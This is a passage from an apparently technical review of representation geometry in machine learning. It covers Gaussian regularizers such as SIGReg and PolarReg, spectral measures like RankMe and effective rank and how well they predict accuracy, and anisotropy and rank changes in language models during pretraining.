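- New inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.
- At every point, the gradient of the labels averages to zero across tasks and is equally large in every direction on average.
- The gradient of the labels is uncorrelated with their curvature. Otherwise, another term of order r₀⁴ appears in the bias.

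Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, argue that isotropic embeddings have an advantage only in the worst case over all tasks, and that natural tasks have structure and can benefit from uneven embeddings. The ridge regression result is indeed a worst-case result. The nearest-neighbor result is an average over tasks, but it relies on the assumption that no direction matters more than another, so the objection applies there too. For example, if most later tasks concern the object in a picture and few concern the lighting, a good embedding might give more variance to the directions that describe the object.

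### SIGReg

To enforce the Gaussian target, Balestriero and LeCun introduced Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization (SIGReg). It relies on the Cramér–Wold theorem, by which two distributions are equal if and only if their projections onto every direction are equal. At each training step, a program draws random unit vectors, projects the batch onto each of them and tests whether the projected values look like a sample from a standard normal distribution. For a direction a, the test statistic is

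T(a) = n ∫ w(t) |φ(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² dt, with φ(t) = (1/n) Σⱼ exp(i t a·zⱼ).

Here φ is the characteristic function of the projected values, a kind of Fourier transform that determines their distribution, and exp(−t²/2) is the characteristic function of the standard normal distribution. The weight w keeps the integral finite. SIGReg averages T over the directions, and Balestriero and LeCun recommend starting with 1,024.

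The LeJEPA loss is a weighted sum of SIGReg and a prediction term, the squared distance between each view's embedding and the average embedding of the image's main views. LeJEPA is named after joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to predict one view's embedding from another's.

SIGReg is closely related to VICReg. If its test checked only whether the projected values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then with many directions LeJEPA would become a form of VICReg. The full test can also detect non-normal distributions that have this mean and standard deviation. As an example, Balestriero and LeCun constructed points that form an X in two dimensions, with both coordinates standard normal and uncorrelated. VICReg's variance and covariance terms don't penalize this shape, but when the points are projected onto one of the diagonals, half of them land exactly on zero,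 which is far from a normal distribution. Balestriero and LeCun then placed the X in two of 512 dimensions and moved the points by gradient descent on SIGReg. With 16 new random directions at each step, the X spread out into a Gaussian cloud.

LeJEPA trained without collapse on about 50 network architectures, and a large image transformer reached 79% on ImageNet. According to Das and Chaudhari, a 2026 variant called VISReg keeps the random projections but compares them with the target using a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the sorted values are from the corresponding quantiles of the target. In their comparison, LeJEPA and VISReg both reached 75.6% with the same large transformer after 100 passes over ImageNet.

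### Low-rank batches that pass the test

Das and Chaudhari tested whether SIGReg can detect missing dimensions. They scored 1,000 control batches, each with 256 independent samples from an isotropic Gaussian in 64 dimensions. A batch passed if its score was below the 95th percentile of the controls. They then chose random r-dimensional subspaces, placed 256 Gaussian points in each, and used gradient descent to move the points within the subspace and lower their SIGReg score.

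With r = 48, every batch passed, and the scores were lower than those of any control batch. With r = 32, where half the dimensions were empty, 90% of the batches passed. In 256 dimensions, even a batch that left three quarters of the dimensions empty passed. For r = 48, using more random directions did not help, and SIGReg rejected the batches only when the batch size reached 1,024.

A variance calculation explains why the batch size matters and the number of directions does not. Suppose that the embeddings come from a Gaussian that fills r of d dimensions evenly, with variance d/r in each. The variance of their projection onto a unit vector a is aᵀCa. Averaged over random directions, this equals 1, exactly as it would for the target. The collapse shows only in how much aᵀCa differs between directions, and the variance of these differences is

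2(d − r) / (r(d + 2)).

Sampling noise can hide the differences between directions. Even for the target distribution, the variance measured from n projected values fluctuates around 1, with a variance of about 2/n. With d = 64 and r = 48, the differences between directions have a variance of 0.010. The noise variance is 0.008 for a batch of 256 and 0.002 for a batch of 1,024, so the differences are clearly visible only in the larger batch. Adding directions makes the average score more precise, but it does not widen the gap between the expected scores of collapsed and control batches, because neither variance depends on the number of directions.

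The formula also implies that wider embeddings need larger batches, because the differences between directions shrink roughly in proportion to 1/d if the share of filled dimensions stays the same.

For r = 32, the differences have a variance of 0.030, almost four times the noise in a batch of 256. Random samples from such a distribution should be easier to detect, so the 90% pass rate probably depends on gradient descent. A control batch never scores zero, because 256 random values do not match a normal distribution exactly. Gradient descent can space the points more evenly than chance would, which lowers the score and can offset the increase from the missing dimensions.

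These findings are consistent with Balestriero and LeCun's proof that tests along single directions detect any deviation from the target, because the proof concerns the limit of infinitely many samples. Balestriero and LeCun expected the number of directions to be the main practical constraint and found the bias from small batches to be minor.

SIGReg is harder to satisfy throughout training than on one batch, since the images and directions change at every step. Still, Das and Chaudhari also found uneven embeddings in trained networks. They used LeJEPA to train an encoder with 64-dimensional embeddings on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller image collection, and computed the participation ratio on 10,000 validation images. The ratio was 22.6 after 40 passes and 40.0 after 200, whereas the target distribution has a ratio of 64. The prediction term may account for part of the gap, because it competes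 with SIGReg. But with the same prediction term, a stricter regularizer kept the ratio between 49 and 53 from the 40th pass on.

The same weakness can affect any target of this kind. Training optimizes a statistic of a finite sample, and a sample can score well on it without having the property it is meant to measure. For example, a batch of 256 samples from an isotropic Gaussian in 64 dimensions has a participation ratio of only about 51 because of sampling noise, so a batch spread perfectly evenly over 52 dimensions would score higher.

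VICReg has the same problem in its default setup, with 2,048 images per batch and d = 8,192 coordinates. If the coordinates are independent and standard normal, sampling noise alone makes the covariance term about 4. If a batch lies in an r-dimensional subspace and has variance 1 in every coordinate, the term can be as low as d/r − 1. A batch that fills only 1,639 dimensions, a fifth of the space, can therefore have as low a covariance term as a sample from the ideal distribution.

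### Magnitude and direction

Das and Chaudhari also argue that the Gaussian target conflicts with LeJEPA's prediction term. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction, but the prediction term makes the two dependent. They assume that the embeddings of all views of image i have the same length, ρᵢ. The prediction term is then proportional to Σᵢ ρᵢ²Dᵢ, where Dᵢ measures how much the directions of those embeddings disagree.

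Suppose two images have disagreements of 0.1 and 0.4, and one embedding must have length 2 and the other length 1. If the image with less disagreement gets the longer embedding, the sum is 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8. If it gets the shorter one, the sum is 1 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.4 = 1.7. Training therefore favors short embeddings for images whose views disagree. These images are often ambiguous between two classes, so length comes to depend on direction. Das and Chaudhari found that in trained encoders, including those trained with SIGReg, embeddings became shorter as their angle to the average embedding of their class increased.

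Their alternative, PolarReg, uses the fact that a random vector in d dimensions is standard Gaussian if and only if its length follows the χ distribution with d degrees of freedom, its direction is uniform on the sphere, and length and direction are independent. PolarReg enforces the first two conditions but not independence. In its basic version, one penalty compares the sorted lengths in a batch with the quantiles of the χ distribution, and another compares the sorted inner products between pairs of directions with the quantiles expected for uniform directions.

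The penalty on directions detects missing dimensions in much smaller batches than SIGReg needs. If n unit vectors lie in an r-dimensional subspace, their average squared inner product is at least (n/r − 1)/(n − 1). For n = 256 and r = 48, this bound is 0.0170, which is about 11 standard deviations above the average of 0.0156 for uniform directions in 64 dimensions (standard deviation about 0.0001). In the experiment, this penalty rejected every low-rank batch that SIGReg had accepted. Batch size still limits what the penalty can detect. With batches of 256 in 64 dimensions, the bound exceeds the uniform average only for subspaces of up to 51 dimensions.

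Das and Chaudhari trained an image transformer with each regularizer for 100 passes over ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and averaged the results over three runs. They also measured how strongly length depended on direction, relative to the variation they got by randomly shuffling the lengths.

| Regularizer | Linear probe accuracy | Dependence of length on direction |
|---|---|---|
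| SIGReg | 78.92% | 86.8 |
| PolarReg, basic version with an independence term | 79.98% | 18.7 |
| PolarReg, basic version | 81.00% | 114.7 |

Enforcing the full Gaussian target more strictly raised accuracy by 1.06 points, and dropping the independence term raised it by another 1.02 points. Both criticisms of LeJEPA therefore have some experimental support. The final version of PolarReg, which pulls each embedding toward a computed target instead of using the two penalties, reached 82.42% accuracy. These gains are modest compared with the effect of tuning the weight on SIGReg, which reportedly changed the accuracy of the original LeJEPA encoders on ImageNet-100 by up to 7.7 points.

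On the full ImageNet dataset, a large transformer trained for 400 passes reached 78.8% with PolarReg and 77.0% with VISReg. The older method iBOT reached 79.8% with a smaller transformer and the same number of passes, but it relies on heuristics that LeJEPA was designed to avoid.

Das and Chaudhari prove that if the embeddings' lengths and directions have the required distributions, every eigenvalue of the uncentered covariance matrix lies within 2/√d of 1 (between 0.88 and 1.12 for d = 256), even if lengths and directions depend on each other. PolarReg's target therefore has a nearly flat spectrum, and the paper does not argue for low-rank embeddings, despite its title. The target differs from an isotropic Gaussian mainly in properties that the spectrum does not capture.

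### The term that ties embeddings to the data

All of these objectives combine a term that spreads representations out with a term that makes the views of an image agree. Representations can be spread out without being useful. If a program assigned each image an independent random vector from an isotropic Gaussian, the spectrum would be nearly flat for a large collection and SIGReg would be at its target level, but the vectors would carry no information about the images. In ablations that removed the agreement term, Barlow Twins fell to chance accuracy, and Bardes and colleagues reported that VICReg could not learn good representations.

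The balance between the terms also matters. VICReg collapsed when all three terms had a weight of 1. It also collapsed when the weight of either the invariance or the variance term alone was raised to 10. It worked when the invariance and variance terms had equal weights of 5 or more and the covariance term had a weight of 1.

In LeJEPA, different mixtures of prediction loss and SIGReg could give similar accuracy, so the SIGReg value alone does not determine how useful the embeddings are. The combined loss was more informative. Across many training settings, Balestriero and LeCun found that lower combined loss went with higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of about −0.85.

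## Correlations between spectral measures and performance

Some researchers leave the loss unchanged, compute a spectral measure for many trained models, and check whether models with higher values perform better. If the relationship were reliable, developers could choose between models without labeled test data, and rewarding the measure would seem reasonable. Researchers have found strong correlations in some groups of models, but these weaken or reverse in others.

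### RankMe

Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 110 image encoders. They trained the encoders on ImageNet with SimCLR, VICReg, two variants of these and the clustering method DINO, varying settings such as the loss weights and the learning rate. They computed RankMe from the embeddings of 25,600 training images and compared it with the accuracy of linear probes on the encoder's output, for ImageNet and ten other image datasets.

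Within each method, higher rank generally went with higher accuracy, most clearly for DINO. But on a dataset of car models, the VICReg encoder with the highest rank was not the best, and some degenerate models with full rank did not fit the trend. Garrido and colleagues therefore call high rank necessary but not sufficient for good performance.

They argue that high rank is necessary for good linear-probe performance because a linear probe cannot add dimensions. Let Y be the matrix of correct outputs, with one row per image and one column per class. If the embeddings have rank R, the squared error of any linear fit without an offset is at least Σᵣ₌ᴿ₊₁ σᵣ(Y)², the sum of the squared singular values of Y beyond the R largest. With 100 equally common classes, all 100 singular values are equal, so embeddings of rank 20 leave at least 80% of the sum of Y's squared entries unexplained.

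This limits the squared error, not the classification accuracy. If an encoder placed 100 classes at equally spaced points on a circle, a linear classifier could separate them perfectly in only two dimensions. But neighboring classes would be close together, so a little noise would cause errors.

Garrido and colleagues choose a hyperparameter without labels by training a model for each candidate value and keeping the model with the highest RankMe. They compare this rule with selection by labeled ImageNet accuracy and by α-ReQ, a measure based on the decay exponent α. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of probes on the selected models' embeddings.

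| Hyperparameter | Chosen with labels | Chosen by RankMe | Chosen by α-ReQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, covariance weight | 59.7% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| VICReg, learning rate | 59.7% | 59.7% | 36.2% |
| SimCLR, temperature | 56.9% | 56.5% | 51.5% |
| SimCLR, learning rate | 56.9% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

Across the nine hyperparameters tested, RankMe's choices were on average less than half a point below those made with labels. Garrido and colleagues had to correct the rule when they trained with wider embeddings on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. They considered ranks above 2,048 unrealistic, so they chose the highest rank below that limit.

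### The decay exponent

*α-ReQ* (Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the best representations have a spectrum with α close to 1, like the spectra neuroscientists have measured in the visual cortex of mice and monkeys. It supports this with two results about linear regression on representations with a power-law spectrum. If α is large, the smallest eigenvalues are tiny and gradient descent is slow, with the number of steps growing as N^α for N training examples. If α is small, the upper bound on the test error is higher. These results suggest an intermediate α, but the specific value 1 comes from earlier work on regression with infinitely many dimensions.

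Agrawal and colleagues then examined layers of nine image networks from three architecture families, and of a ResNet-50 trained with four different objectives. On STL10, an object recognition dataset, the correlation between α and probe accuracy was −0.922 among layers with α above 1. The paper also reports −0.922 for layers with α below 1, but the minus sign there may be a misprint, because accuracy should rise with α in that range if 1 is the best value.

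The comparison also mixes layers of different depths. Deeper layers had values of α closer to 1 and did better on the tasks, as expected in networks trained for object recognition. Depth could therefore produce much of the correlation even if the spectrum had no effect on accuracy.

Their experiments on choosing hyperparameters avoid this problem by comparing whole training runs. When they varied the redundancy weight, projector width and learning rate of Barlow Twins, α tracked accuracy on two datasets, while the training loss did not distinguish good models from bad ones. Computing α was about 15 times faster than training a probe. Their selection algorithm still needs some labels, because it trains probes on a few models to find the best range of α.

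Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a spectral measure alone cannot guarantee good performance. Shuffling good representations among the images would leave the spectrum unchanged, but a probe could no longer predict the labels.

### Comparisons across architectures

Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, tested seven measures on 260 pretrained vision models and six datasets. They used the encoder's output because developers rarely publish the projector. Across all models, the rank correlation between RankMe and linear probe accuracy was only 0.09 to 0.46, depending on the dataset. The correlation was much stronger within each of four architecture families. It was statistically significant in 23 of 24 combinations of family and dataset, and above 0.7 in 13 of them.

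Output width may explain much of this correlation, because larger networks in a family often have wider outputs, which permit a higher rank, and also tend to be more accurate. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by output width, most of the strong correlations disappeared. In the RegNet family, correlations between 0.70 and 0.94 fell to between −0.83 and 0.12.

The correlation with accuracy also depended on the training objective. For the 32 self-supervised models, the stable rank of the centered representations correlated with accuracy on all six datasets, with coefficients from 0.37 to 0.89. For the 209 models trained with labels, the coefficients ranged from −0.28 to 0.36. The decay exponent α was a poor predictor of accuracy. Among models with α below 1, accuracy fell as α approached 1 on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Places-365, which contradicts the proposal that α near 1 is optimal.

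The most consistent predictor was intrinsic dimension, a measure of local dimensionality based on the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbors. Lower values correlated with higher accuracy on all six datasets (−0.18 to −0.76). A low intrinsic dimension is compatible with a high rank. For example, a curve that winds through three-dimensional space has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its covariance matrix has rank 3.

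### Partial collapse in small SimSiam models

The spectrum is more informative when collapse is the problem. Li, Efros and Pathak (2022), in *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, found such a case in SimSiam, which has no negative examples or variance term. With a ResNet-50 encoder, SimSiam reached 68.1% linear probe accuracy on ImageNet. With the smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, it reached only 30.0% and 16.8%. BYOL, a similar method that adds a slowly updated copy of the network, reached 47.6% with ResNet-18, so ResNet-18 can learn much more than it did with SimSiam.

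To test whether the amount of data mattered, they trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on between 1% and 100% of ImageNet, for 500,000 steps each time. Accuracy, measured with a nearest-neighbor classifier, peaked at 5% of the data for ResNet-18 and at 10% for ResNet-34, then fell as more data was added. In ResNet-18 models trained on at least 5% of the data, about 80 of the 512 singular values were close to zero. A model that is too small for its data thus loses some dimensions without collapsing completely. Width helped more than depth. A 26-layer network with 2,048 outputs reached 61.7% accuracy, although it had fewer parameters than ResNet-34, which has 512 outputs.

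Li, Efros and Pathak measured collapse by adding up the singular values from largest to smallest and averaging the running share of the total. This average is about 0.5 for a flat spectrum and 1 when only one direction remains. They tried to predict the linear probe accuracy of 22 models from this average and the training loss.

| Predictors | Share of variance in accuracy explained (R²) |
|---|---|
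| Training loss | 0.06 |
| Collapse measure | 0.21 |
| Both | 0.95 |

Each predictor is weak alone because collapse also lowers the loss, by making one view's representation easier to predict from the other's. A low loss can mean that the model has learned well or that it has collapsed, and a model with a full spectrum may have learned little. The ResNet-18 trained on 5% of ImageNet had collapsed slightly more than the one trained on 1%, but it had a much lower loss and the best accuracy of the ResNet-18 models in that experiment. The R² of 0.95 was measured on the same 22 models used for the fit, so predictions for other models could be worse.

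They also prevented the collapse by splitting ImageNet into 100 chunks and training on one chunk after another, with the same total number of steps. This raised accuracy from 30.0% to 44.5% for ResNet-18 and from 16.8% to 45.0% for ResNet-34. It lowered accuracy for two models that had not collapsed, ResNet-50 (from 68.1% to 55.9%) and BYOL with ResNet-18.

### Effective rank in language-model weights

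Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small language models with 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings. Their main measure is the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which converts the final representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because this measure describes weights rather than activations, it does not directly show how the rank of a model's representations relates to its performance. The effective rank of the final-layer representations varied much less between models, and it did not explain the differences in performance either.

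The best models often had unembedding matrices with high effective rank, but many weak models did too. Among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, the effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of the maximum. Many of the weak models with high effective rank had trained on relatively little text in large batches.

Kulkarni and colleagues then varied one training setting at a time. Larger batches raised the rank, but the loss was lowest at an intermediate batch size. Decaying the learning rate to 10% of its peak, instead of closer to zero, raised the rank and the loss. Stronger weight decay raised the rank, whereas *Rank Minimization, Alignment and Weight Decay in Neural Networks* found that it lowered the rank of weight matrices in other networks. The smallest models had the lowest loss with weak weight decay, even though weak decay reduced their rank. Training on more text raised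 the rank and lowered the loss, but those runs also used larger batches, which could explain some of the increase in rank.

Kulkarni and colleagues also tested whether low rank causes saturation, a rise in the loss of some small models late in training. Earlier studies had attributed saturation to low rank, based on the Pythia family of models. In the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, the loss rises as the effective rank drops sharply. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model with the same configuration except for the arrangement of its attention layers, and neither change occurred. When they used less text and smaller batches, the model's rank fell substantially but its loss still did not rise, so low rank is not enough to cause saturation.

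The other test was quantization, which stores a trained model's weights with fewer bits. In this test, 4-million-parameter models with lower rank did almost always have a higher loss after quantization. Some models with very low rank performed well before quantization but much worse afterwards, so their weakness had not shown in the ordinary loss. The relationship was weaker at 28 million parameters and inconsistent at 75 million.

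### Variance between class means

Only variation in certain directions affects a classifier. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) uses this to explain why classifiers built on self-supervised encoders can be accurate with only a few labeled examples.

In networks trained with labels, the representations of each class often shrink toward the class mean late in training, which is part of a pattern called neural collapse. Researchers can measure this by comparing the total variance within two classes to the squared distance between their means:

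Vᵢⱼ = (vᵢ + vⱼ) / ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²,

where μᵢ is the mean of class i and vᵢ is its variance summed over all directions. Self-supervised encoders often have a large Vᵢⱼ even when classification works well. The directional version counts only the variance along the line between the means:

Ṽᵢⱼ = uᵀΣᵢu / ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²,

where u is the unit vector from μᵢ to μⱼ and Σᵢ is the covariance matrix of class i.

Suppose a classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean. It mistakes a member of class i for class j only if the representation lies past the midpoint between the means, measured along u. Movement in any perpendicular direction changes both distances equally. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a variable with a given variance can exceed its mean by a given amount, then shows that the probability of this mistake is at most

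4Ṽᵢⱼ / (1 + 4Ṽᵢⱼ) ≤ 4Ṽᵢⱼ.

The factor 4 is the best possible for a bound that relies only on variances.

In practice, the classifier has to estimate each mean from m labeled examples. If all classes have the same total variance, the bound becomes

average error ≤ (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (4Ṽᵢⱼ + Rᵢⱼ),

where C is the number of classes and Rᵢⱼ is the cost of estimating the means. Rᵢⱼ depends on the variance in all directions, but it shrinks toward zero as m grows. Total spread is therefore harmless only when there are enough labeled examples for its size. The first term stays the same however many examples there are.

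For example, take two Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions whose means are 4 apart. The variance is 0.25 along the line between them and either 0.1 or 1 in each of the other 99 directions.

| | Variance 0.1 in other directions | Variance 1 in other directions |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of all representations | 46 | 97 |
| Total variance measure Vᵢⱼ | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| Directional measure Ṽᵢⱼ | 0.016 | 0.016 |
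| Error with known means | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Error with 5 examples per class | about 0.02% | about 12% |

The extra variance doubles the effective rank. It doesn't change the error when the means are known, but it makes the classifier much worse with five examples per class.

Luthra and colleagues found that the directional measure fell during training in several kinds of self-supervised models, while the total measure stayed large. Galanti (2026) explains in *Directional Neural Collapse*, a summary of the work, that the bound applies to simple classifiers on a fixed encoder and does not predict an exact accuracy.

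The paper also gives a reason why some minimum number of dimensions is useful. If two independent labelings each split the data evenly in two, with equal distances between the class means, then the cosine between their separating directions is at most 2√Ṽ in absolute value. An encoder with small Ṽ for many independent labelings, such as shape, color and size, therefore needs many nearly perpendicular directions. These directions have to correspond to the labels, and one cannot tell from the spectrum whether they do.

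### From correlation to optimization

Four causal links are enough to explain why rank can correlate with accuracy without being a good target:

- Training choices → useful variation → accuracy
- Useful variation → rank
- Other variation → rank
- Training choices → accuracy, through effects that do not involve the spectrum

In this diagram, rank does not itself affect accuracy. The two correlate because they share causes, such as training on more data, which can increase useful variation, meaning the differences between representations that later tasks depend on. Garrido and colleagues advise comparing only runs of the same method, which holds some of the shared causes fixed.

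Suppose a rank score is the sum of useful and other variation, and the two vary independently across models trained in the usual way, with standard deviations of 3 and 1. If accuracy depends only on useful variation, its correlation with the score is about 0.95. If both kinds of variation are normally distributed, a model that scores 10 points above average has, on average, 9 points more useful variation. Choosing the model with the highest score works well here only because other variation differs little between the models.

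In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) found a case where selection fails. Kakati trained small encoders with a simplified version of LeJEPA on synthetic images generated from three known factors, and used linear probes at regular points in training to measure how well the representations predicted those factors. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the probes' accuracy rose and then dropped sharply, while the loss kept trending down and RankMe rose. Nonlinear probes showed the drop too.

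In every run that declined, the checkpoint with the highest RankMe came at or after the start of the decline. The probes' R² at that checkpoint was a median of 0.21 lower than at the best one, the same loss as from taking the last checkpoint. Three of ten runs declined with the SIGReg weight that Balestriero and LeCun recommend, but Kakati tested only one image generator and small encoders, so it is unclear how common such declines are.

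Deliberately changing the spectrum tests its effect on performance more directly than a correlation does. In *Exploring the Gap Between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning*, He and Ozay (2022) processed trained encoders so that their eigenvalues decayed at a chosen rate. This improved results with few labels across several training methods and architectures. However, their method sets a particular rate of decay rather than maximizing rank.

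Rewarding a measure during training puts more pressure on it than using it to select among finished runs. A developer who picks the best of 20 runs can only choose among spectra that normal training produced, but a reward such as Tang and Yang's stable rank can produce spectra that none of those runs would have. In the numerical example, training could raise the score by 10 points by increasing only the other variation, which would not improve accuracy. If the model has limited capacity and the added variation displaces useful variation, accuracy falls while the score rises.

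## Observations of language-model geometry during training

The spectrum of a language model's representations changes a great deal during ordinary training, even though the loss has no term for it. Those changes are the baseline for judging the effects of a spectral reward. Researchers first studied anisotropy in word vectors and later tracked effective rank from the start of pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning.

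### Anisotropy in word vectors

A language model has one input vector and one output vector for every token in its vocabulary. The input vector represents the token when it occurs in a text, and the output vector is used to score it as a possible next token. Some models use the same table of vectors for both, which is called weight tying.

In 2019, Gao, He and colleagues described a "representation degeneration problem" in models that generate text, in which the learned token vectors crowd into a narrow cone. The gradient of the usual loss suggests a cause. Suppose the model's final representation of a context is h and it gives token i a probability of qᵢ. A training step of size η changes the token's output vector by

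Δwᵢ = η (yᵢ − qᵢ) h,

where yᵢ is 1 if token i is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. A rare token is almost never correct, so nearly every step pushes its vector slightly away from h. If the representations of different contexts have a nonzero mean, the pushes on all rare tokens point in roughly the same direction, opposite to that mean.

For example, two rare tokens might have the perpendicular vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If training shifts both by (0, 0, −2), they become (1, 0, −2) and (0, 1, −2), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. The difference between the vectors does not change, so this kind of anisotropy can appear without changing the centered spectrum.

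With weight tying, the pushes also affect the input vectors. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that tied embedding tables resemble the output tables of untied models more than those models' input tables. The starting point also affects degeneration. In *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024), a randomly initialized BART text model had clearly degenerated after 1,000 training steps, and its token vectors looked like a narrow cone after 3,000. A pretrained BART did not degenerate in this way during further training.

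*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) covers representations inside the network, which depend on the surrounding text. Ethayarajh measured anisotropy in each layer of GPT-2, BERT and the older recurrent model ELMo by computing the average cosine between the representations of randomly chosen words from different contexts. In GPT-2, this average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. Anisotropy generally increased with depth in the other models too, with exceptions such as BERT's second-to-last layer, which was much more anisotropic than its last.

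A model's representations can have a high average cosine and still depend on context. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99 and occurrences of one word in different contexts have an average of 0.95, those occurrences differ from one another more than random words do. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random words from the average for occurrences of the same word. After this adjustment, the last layer of GPT-2 had the most context-specific representations, although its raw cosines were the highest.

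### A few large coordinates

Later work traced much of the anisotropy to a few coordinates with very large values. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) summarizes several studies in which a few axes dominated the variance. It also reports that penalties meant to reduce anisotropy have had mixed results.

A single coordinate can produce an average cosine like the one in GPT-2's middle layers. Suppose that 767 of a representation's 768 coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the remaining one always equals 34. The average cosine is then about 34² / (34² + 767) = 0.60. Without that coordinate, it would be about zero.

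A constant coordinate does not affect the centered spectrum. If the large coordinate instead varies around zero with a standard deviation of 34, it accounts for 60% of the variance. The stable rank is then 1.7 and the effective rank about 28, although the variance of the other 767 directions is unchanged. A low rank can therefore come from one direction with very large variance as well as from the loss of many low-variance directions.

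Unusual tokens can have a similar effect. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (Roger, Legate and colleagues, 2026) left out the first position in each sequence when computing the effective rank of a language model's representations. Many attention operations place much of their weight on that position, and its representation can distort the result.

### Six recent models

Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured the input tables of six recent models.

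| Model | Average cosine | Length of the mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Shravan describes GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model, excluding SmolLM2. That comparison uses the length of the mean vector, which depends on the scale of the vectors in the table. If all the vectors have the same length, the squared length of their mean is roughly that length squared times their average cosine. On this assumption, the vectors are about 100 units long in GPT-OSS-120B and about 1 unit long in Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the difference therefore comes from scale, and GPT-OSS-120B is less anisotropic than Llama-3.2-1B by average cosine.

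SmolLM2, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3, which Shravan lists as typical examples of models with weight tying, have higher cosines than Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3-Base, which have separate input and output tables. This fits the explanation based on output gradients, but the difference could also be due to size, since the tied models are much smaller. These values can't be compared with Ethayarajh's because they come from input vectors, which do not depend on context.

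### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues tracked the centered spectrum during pretraining in OLMo-2 and Pythia, two model families whose developers had published checkpoints from throughout training. At each checkpoint, they fed the model 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens and computed the effective rank and the decay exponent α from the final-layer representations of each text's last token.

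The training loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again:

- **Collapse.** While the learning rate was still ramping up, the representations rapidly collapsed onto a few dominant directions. An OLMo-2 7B checkpoint from this period produced repetitive text that had little to do with the prompt.
- **Expansion.** The effective rank then grew by a factor of two to three. Li and colleagues call this phase "entropy-seeking".
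- **Contraction.** Variance became concentrated in the leading directions again and the effective rank fell, in what they call the "compression-seeking" phase.

The same sequence appeared in intermediate layers, on other text collections and in models with fewer than a billion parameters. The rank of OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and contraction late in training.

To find out what the models learned in each phase, Li and colleagues compared Pythia models with an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest phrase at the end of the text that also occurs in the training data and predicts the next token by counting which tokens followed it there. On questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, this phrase had four tokens or fewer in 72% of cases. A high correlation between the two models' probabilities therefore means that the language model has learned the statistics of short phrases.

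This correlation increased during the expansion and peaked near its end. During the contraction, it leveled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time the correlation leveled off, so most of the improvement came during the contraction.

Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short phrases during the expansion and long-range dependencies during the contraction. The evidence for short phrases is more direct, because they measured how well the models matched phrase statistics. The evidence for long-range dependencies relies on TriviaQA, which also tests knowledge of facts, so scores could improve during the contraction because the models learned rarer facts late in training.

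### A toy model of the phases

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear model trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for next-token prediction. The model maps each example s to a representation fₛ and scores each class i by the product wᵢ·fₛ. The classes play the role of tokens. With yₛᵢ and qₛᵢ defined as above for each example, gradient descent gives

dwᵢ/dt = η Σₛ (yₛᵢ − qₛᵢ) fₛ and dfₛ/dt = η Σᵢ (yₛᵢ − qₛᵢ) wᵢ.

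The second equation assumes that the inputs are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, so that learning one example does not directly change the representation of another.

Let F be the matrix of representations, W the matrix of class vectors and E the matrix of errors yₛᵢ − qₛᵢ. If F and W start with matching singular values and directions, they continue to match, and each shared singular value follows

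dσₖ/dt = η gₖσₖ, with gₖ = uₖᵀEvₖ,

where uₖ describes how direction k varies across examples and vₖ how it varies across classes. Li and colleagues draw two conclusions. Frequent classes contribute more errors at the start, so the model learns them first. Directions that are already large also grow faster in absolute terms, so the model tends to use them for new information.

As in the one-layer contrastive model, growth in proportion to size would not change the effective rank if gₖ were the same for every direction. The rank changes because the errors align more closely with some directions than with others, and this alignment shifts as the model learns.

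In the simulation, the frequent classes separated first, and the directions of F and W became aligned. The representations then expanded as predictions for the frequent classes became more confident, which raised the effective rank. Finally, the rare classes began to separate. The model had too few dimensions to give them their own directions, so it reused existing ones. The leading singular value grew faster than the next, and the effective rank fell.

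The contraction required both unequal class frequencies and a narrow representation. The effective rank kept rising when the classes were equally common. It also kept rising with four classes in three dimensions. Three dimensions are enough for four classes because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. When Li and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with squared error, the rank rose and quickly leveled off.

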